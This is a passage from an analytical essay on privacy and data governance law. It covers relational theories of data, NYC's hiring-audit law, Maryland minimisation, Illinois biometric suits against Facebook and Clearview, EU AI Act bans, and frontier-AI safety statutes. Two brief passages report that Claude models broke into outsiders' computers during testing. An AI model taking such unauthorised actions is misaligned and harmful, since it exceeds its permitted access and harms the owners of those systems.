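In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen argues that the most important thing about data is how it connects people. She calls the link between a person and the company collecting her data vertical, and the links between that person and everyone who resembles her horizontal. Consent, duties of loyalty and rights to delete one's data all concern the vertical link. In her main example, a man gives a company pictures of his tattoos, the company trains a system to recognise tattoos, and immigration officers use it to detain another man with similar ones. Giving the first man more control over his pictures would not help the detained man, whose interests nobody represented when the data changed hands.

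Viljoen concludes that decisions about data should be public decisions that take account of everyone with a stake in them and aim at equality between groups. Sometimes that would mean collecting less data, and sometimes more. To share out water fairly in a drought, for example, a city might need detailed records of water use from households that would rather not provide them. A privacy law based on individual choice has trouble justifying that collection. Assemblies and data trusts are attempts to build institutions for making these public decisions, though a parliament or a public agency could make them too.

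This theory explains the dentist's position, and Ana's, better than any other here, and it covers harm to society from the start. But democratic control can still lead to harmful decisions. Elected governments run immigration detention, and a majority might approve the tattoo system. Viljoen's commitment to equality is supposed to rule that out, so the man in detention would depend on that commitment for protection rather than on the vote, and a court or a constitution would have to enforce it against the majority.

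Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the Individual* (2021) makes a similar argument about AI, focusing on harm to society as a whole, such as damage to democracy, equality or the rule of law. If a biased system makes court decisions impossible to explain, it may harm a defendant, but it also weakens the rule of law for people who never go to court. European law mostly relies on injured people to complain, which fails when they don't know about the injury, when each person's share of it is tiny, or when they consented and so have no complaint to bring.

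Smuha takes her remedies from environmental law as well. She wants compulsory impact assessments that the public can comment on, and independent bodies to monitor what AI does to society. People would also have the right to obtain information, take part in public decisions about AI and go to court, without having to prove that the system had harmed them personally. A campaign group could then challenge a system on behalf of the public, whose members can't each be asked for consent. The likely objection is that judges are badly placed to decide whether a chatbot is damaging democracy, because people disagree about what democracy requires and the evidence is often weak. Judges are better at checking whether an agency did the assessment and answered the comments, which is mostly what they do in environmental cases.

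### How much should privacy law cover?

Several of these proposals would extend privacy law well beyond secrets and snooping, which makes some privacy scholars uneasy. Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, complain that the field now accepts as a privacy problem more or less anything that courts and established scholars call one. They suggest that a privacy problem must involve observation, which exposes people to an unbalanced relationship over information and leaves them vulnerable or powerless.

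The depressed borrowers would pass this test. A lender has read their posts, knows much more about them than they know about it, and can refuse them without their finding out. The women whom users undressed with Grok are a less obvious case, because users needed only a photo that was already public and the harm came from a fabricated picture. The American law that helps some of them punishes publication and orders removal, and doesn't depend on a theory of data protection. Nobody would call it a privacy problem when an AI model breaks into a stranger's computer during testing, although the stranger didn't consent either.

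Labelling a harm as a privacy problem has practical consequences. Angel and Calo note that US courts demand unusually strong proof of harm in privacy cases, so a person refused a loan because of an illness may do better to sue for discrimination. Agencies also differ in expertise, and the civil rights lawyers at the Department of Justice know more about discrimination than the FTC does. Protecting privacy can also conflict with preventing discrimination. Testing a hiring system for bias requires examining applicants' personal data, which a strict data minimisation rule might not allow the firm to keep.

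Dwork made a similar point with Deirdre Mulligan in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* (2013). They argued that software does real harm when it sorts people into groups and shows each group a narrower view of the world, but that this harm is not a loss of privacy and privacy controls won't fix it. Viljoen partly agrees, since she writes about "informational" harms and looks outside privacy law for institutions to handle them.

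This suggests that the remedies belong in several laws rather than a single privacy statute. It doesn't show that the harms should go unregulated. Minimisation suits the dentist's phone number. The borrowers need a lending rule that applies wherever the lender got its information, and damage to elections probably needs election law. Dividing the remedies this way risks leaving some harms covered by no law, particularly inferences about people who fit no group that discrimination law recognises.

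The table compares what each design could do if somebody enforced it.

| Design | Defective consent | Harm to identifiable third parties | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murky consent | Limits what a poor consent permits | Only if a regulator finds the risk unreasonable | Same |
| Proof of understanding | Could largely cure it | None | None |
| Consent as friction | Makes weak consent harder to rely on | Strong where the law requires the third party's own consent | Indirect, by making some businesses unprofitable |
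| Duty of loyalty | Strong for customers | Weak, unless they are customers too | Weak |
| Data minimisation | Strong, because the limit applies anyway | Good for data about them, weaker for inferences | Partial |
| Bans on particular uses | Strong for the uses covered | Strong for the uses covered | Depends on the ban |
| Contextual integrity | Strong in principle | Good, but hard to turn into rules | Partial |
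| Impact assessments | Little | Reveal harm without stopping it | Same |
| Data taxes | Little | Good only if the rate is right | Good only if the rate is right |
| Mediated sharing | None | Strong against inferences, if people trust the mediator | Little |
| Differential privacy | Protects people in the data even if they misunderstood | Little | Little |
| Collective governance | Makes individual consent less important | Good if the rules protect minorities | Strongest in principle |

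## How have the alternatives worked in practice?

Lawmakers have tried versions of several of the scholars' proposals. Some of these laws are only months old, but others have already led to lawsuits, fines and official audits. New York City's law on software that screens job applicants relies on notice, so it is a useful comparison for the stronger designs.

### Notice for job applicants

An employer that buys screening software agrees to the vendor's terms, but the applicants the software ranks are third parties to that agreement. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is meant to protect them through disclosure. Employers that use such software for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the software.

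The auditor compares selection rates. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/50, or 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 still complies with the law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers within months of the law taking effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool decides alone, counts for more than any other factor or overrules human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may think its tool falls outside the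 law, or may be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this uncertainty.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a bad result could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. More than a year after the law took effect, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair, or perhaps because employers with worse results posted nothing.

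An applicant who does see a notice gains little from it. The employer must tell her in the notice how to ask for a different selection process, but doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it, so her only sure way to avoid the tool is not to apply. She can't sue under Local Law 144, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied on complaints to enforce it.

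The state comptroller examined enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

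The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement in general under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. If he turns to the hiring law, more employers may post audits, but the law still won't let him stop them from using biased tools.

### Maryland's limit on collection

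Maryland has gone further than other US states in applying data minimisation. Under its Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect on 1 October 2025, a firm may collect only the personal data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service the consumer requested, even if she consents to more (Morgan Lewis, *Contextualizing Maryland’s New Data Privacy Act*, 2025). Other states typically let a firm collect more if it discloses the purpose or obtains consent.

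The rule for sensitive data, such as health information, is even tighter. A firm may collect or use it only when "strictly necessary" for the requested service, and may not sell it. Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* treats the ban on sales as absolute, but Troutman (2024) points to an exception when a consumer directs the firm to disclose her data, which requires more than ordinary consent. In either case, a firm can't make a forbidden practice lawful by disclosing it in its privacy policy.

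The wording may even protect people who never dealt with the firm. The statute, as quoted in Manatt's *Now in Effect*, requires that the service be "requested by the consumer to whom the data pertains". The phone number in the messaging app's upload pertains to the dentist, who has requested nothing. Read literally, the law would forbid the app to collect his number at all.

A strict reading would also forbid a florist to take the recipient's address, so a court will probably look for a looser one. The court could let the app use the number for its user's request and then require the app to delete it. Target's guesses about which customers were pregnant would be harder to defend, because the women had asked only to buy groceries and lotion.

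It is too early to judge the results of Maryland's privacy law. It covers only data processing from 1 April 2026 onwards (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland’s Comprehensive Privacy Law*). Until 1 April 2027, the attorney general must consider giving a firm 60 days to fix an alleged violation before taking it to court. The statute doesn't define "reasonably necessary and proportionate", and the attorney general had issued no guidance by October 2025, so the phrase's meaning will depend largely on the first cases.

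Individuals have to rely on the attorney general to bring those cases. An official can act for a dentist who has no idea that a firm holds his number, which is an advantage over a system that relies on complaints. But she has to find out about the practice herself, with a limited staff and many firms to watch.

### Suing without being a customer

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets individuals sue a company that collects their fingerprints or face geometry without a written release. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal costs. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they don't have to prove any injury beyond the violation itself. That removes a common obstacle in privacy cases, where each victim's loss is real but hard to put a price on.

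Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that recognised its users' faces in photos. It shut the system down in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, most of them belonging to people outside Illinois.

People without accounts did less well. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued the company for analysing photos of him that his friends had uploaded. A trial judge thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from people it had no relationship with. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning and said the law protects non-users too. Zellmer still lost, because the temporary code Facebook made from a non-user's face couldn't be used to identify that person.

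The largest test of whether the Illinois law protects strangers concerns Clearview AI, an American company that collects photos of faces from public websites. A customer submits a picture of an unidentified person and receives other pictures of that person, with links to the sites they came from. Clearview says it has collected more than 60 billion images worldwide, and hardly any of the people in them have been its customers.

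In May 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois law, and agreed to let Illinois residents opt out. The ban protects even people who have never heard of the company, while the opt-out helps only residents who know about it and send Clearview a photo, which the company uses to identify the face it has to hide.

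Other people had sued Clearview for money on behalf of everyone in the US whose face was in its database, but the company didn't have much. If a million Illinois residents had each won the minimum $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value of $225 million in January 2024.

The parties therefore agreed in 2023 that the victims would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million. They would be paid if the company went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

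Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. If one million people from Illinois, two million from the other three states and seven million from the rest of the country filed claims, there would be 27 million shares worth about $1.92 each before legal fees. Someone in Illinois would receive about $19, and someone in Ohio would receive less than $2.

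Two people in the one-share group objected that victims would be paid more if the invasion of their privacy expanded. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan coalition of states supported them and asked for at least a nationwide opt-out. In *In re: Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court set the settlement aside on 13 July 2026 for a narrower reason. It found that everyone who had approved the split on behalf of the victims came from the favoured states. None of the eight original representatives had agreed to the settlement, and the victims' lawyers had replaced them all.

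A class settlement is a group decision that binds members who don't opt out, including those who never learn that they belong to the group. The court's ruling shows that someone in the negotiations must represent the members who will get least. But Hamilton also held that the equity stake and the absence of a ban were not unfair in themselves. Outside the four favoured states, the claims rested on the untested idea that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself with photos that anyone could see. A trial was also likely to bankrupt the company before it paid the victims anything. More than six years after the first lawsuits, the class members have no settlement, and the parties must negotiate again or continue the case.

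### European fines that nobody collected

European regulators had a stronger legal position, since the GDPR requires a lawful basis for handling a stranger's photo even if it is public. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview nearly €100 million in total, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). In April 2025, the Greek investigative outlet Solomon (2025) found that Clearview had paid none of the fines and apparently hadn't deleted Europeans' data. France had added a penalty for disobeying its order, with no evident effect.

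European law gave people strong protections, but regulators have struggled to enforce them against Clearview because it has no EU office with a bank account they could seize. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that in 2025 the Italian authority was still working with US officials to formally notify the company of a fine from 2022. The American claims were weaker but got further because Clearview has to obey American courts.

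In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law allows prison sentences for some data protection offences, and executives may care more about being able to travel to Europe than about fines they don't intend to pay.

Clearview did contest the British case. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. In 2023 a tribunal held that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025. In December it gave Clearview permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

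UK law reaches a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Court of Appeal has to decide whether Clearview does any monitoring itself, whether its clients' monitoring counts, and whether serving foreign governments takes the company outside the law. Clearview also argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That is presumably true if it can't tell British faces from others and would have to delete them all, but a business built on data it had no right to collect should expect that risk.

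### Bans on particular uses

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright. One is building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet, as Clearview did. The Act also bans systems that rate people's social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated settings, and systems that read emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Employees can't waive the ban on emotion reading, so it protects even those who feel unable to refuse. Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine companies that break these bans up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

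These bans protect passers-by as well as customers, but the Act doesn't compensate them. A passer-by can complain to a regulator, but has to seek damages under the GDPR or national law. The Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect only this month, so it's too early to know how well it works. The older bans may be hard to enforce against a company like Clearview for the same reason that the fines were.

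American law has also produced a ban, though only for one firm. The FTC has long had the power to stop a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that greater benefits don't outweigh. In December 2023 it used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had run facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, without telling customers.

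The FTC alleged that the software often matched innocent shoppers to people on Rite Aid's list, and that these errors were more common in areas with large Black or Asian populations. In one five-day period, the software produced more than 900 alerts for a single person's image, in over 130 stores. Staff followed shoppers, accused them in front of their families or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security, and had to delete the photos and any software it had developed from them.

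A sign at the door would not have solved this, since a person who needs medicine can't easily go elsewhere and a shopper can't correct a false match she doesn't know about. The order banned the use itself, but it came three years after Rite Aid had stopped, and it gave no money to the girl or the other shoppers. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, before most of the ban had run. The order may influence other shops as a precedent, though an FTC with different priorities could decline to follow it.

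### Assessments written before the harm

Few organisations publish the impact assessments that the GDPR requires, so most of the evidence on how well they carry them out comes from cases that went wrong. The British government began its Covid contact-tracing programme in May 2020 and admitted two months later that it had not done the assessment. The programme was launched in an emergency, but contact tracing collects the names and numbers of people's friends, so the assessment should have considered third parties in particular.

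A missing assessment is easier to prove than an inadequate one, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found an assessment inadequate. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had sued South Wales Police for scanning his face while he was shopping and again at a protest. The court found that the force's assessment had failed to address the risks properly because it wrongly assumed that scanning the crowd didn't interfere with people's right to privacy. It also held that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

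Bridges won even though he had never agreed to anything. He sought no damages, and the force later resumed using the technology under new policies. The case therefore fits the worry about environmental assessments that a court may make an organisation reconsider without making it stop.

Assessments seem to have more effect when somebody other than the seller writes them. In 2018 the Dutch government hired a consultancy to assess the version of Microsoft Office on its own computers, and published the findings. The consultancy identified eight high risks, mainly because Microsoft was collecting data on how civil servants used the software without explaining this properly. Microsoft changed the product, and a follow-up the next year found that it had dealt with the risks in the main desktop version. The assessor was independent, but the Dutch state also had bargaining power that the dentist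 doesn't have over an app, because it was a customer with some 300,000 workstations and could switch to another supplier.

### Safety duties on AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first US state law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, and its requirements apply whether or not users have accepted any terms. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn about serious dangers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

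New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as an ethics committee can veto a medical trial. The final law dropped this ban and kept the duties to publish and report.

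Both laws therefore rely on disclosure again, though for different readers. Regulators, journalists and rival researchers may study a safety framework, and a developer that breaks its own commitments can be fined. But developers write their own frameworks, and California doesn't say how much risk is too much. The FTC's early privacy cases had a similar weakness, because a firm that promised little had few promises it could break.

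The Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Their value will depend partly on whether auditors judge the danger itself or only check that a company followed its own document. New York's hiring law shows how little an audit can achieve if a bad result has no consequences.

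These laws also cover a narrow set of harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sexualised images of a woman on X fall far outside that definition. The break-ins by Claude models during testing probably aren't covered either, since the law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Anthropic disclosed them without any apparent duty to do so under SB 53. The organisations whose systems the models entered couldn't use SB 53 to claim compensation and would have to rely on ordinary computer crime or negligence law.

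Nobody can yet say whether the laws make disasters less likely. California's emergency services office is due to start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, without companies' names. Even then, a year without catastrophes would be weak evidence that the laws work, because most years without these laws had none either.

### What the rules cost

The clearest drawback of the Illinois law is that some products aren't available there. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo in the state, because the dog learns to recognise the faces of the people around it. In 2022 Meta temporarily switched off some face filters for users in Illinois and Texas, although it denied that the filters used facial recognition. Nobody has estimated what losses like these are worth to the people affected. They are probably small for each person, but many of the harms the law prevents are also small.

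Damages have been a heavier burden for some employers. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each fingerprint scan was a separate violation. The burger chain White Castle, which used fingerprints to give workers access to its computers, estimated that it could owe $17 billion for about 9,500 employees. Under that rule, a worker who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 days could claim at least $1 million. The state changed the law in 2024 so that she can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind, and a federal appeals court applied the change to older cases on 1 April 2026 (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). Her claim would now be worth $1,000, or $5,000 if her employer had acted recklessly.

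The best evidence on smaller firms comes from the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the fall in new apps matters more because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will become popular.

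*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after the GDPR took effect. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so the market became about 17% more concentrated. The increase came mainly from suppliers that use personal data, and the websites' consent requests did not explain it. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

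Both studies suggest that lawmakers should consider company size, and some have. California's SB 53 imposes lighter requirements on developers with revenue below $500 million, and Maryland's law generally exempts firms that handle the data of fewer than 35,000 residents. The Illinois biometric law has no such threshold, so a shop with ten employees and a fingerprint time clock faces the same damages per person as Facebook.

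Size thresholds are poorly suited to some harms to third parties. An app with 20,000 users in Maryland might hold the phone numbers of a million other people, and whether the law applies to it could depend on whether those people count as consumers whose data it handles. Clearview was a start-up that couldn't afford to pay its victims.

The alternatives can also harm third parties. The trial judge in the Clearview case noted that the company's database had helped to solve crimes and exonerate wrongly convicted people. A prisoner whom a photo search could clear has little say in an order to delete the database, just as the people in it had little say in its creation.
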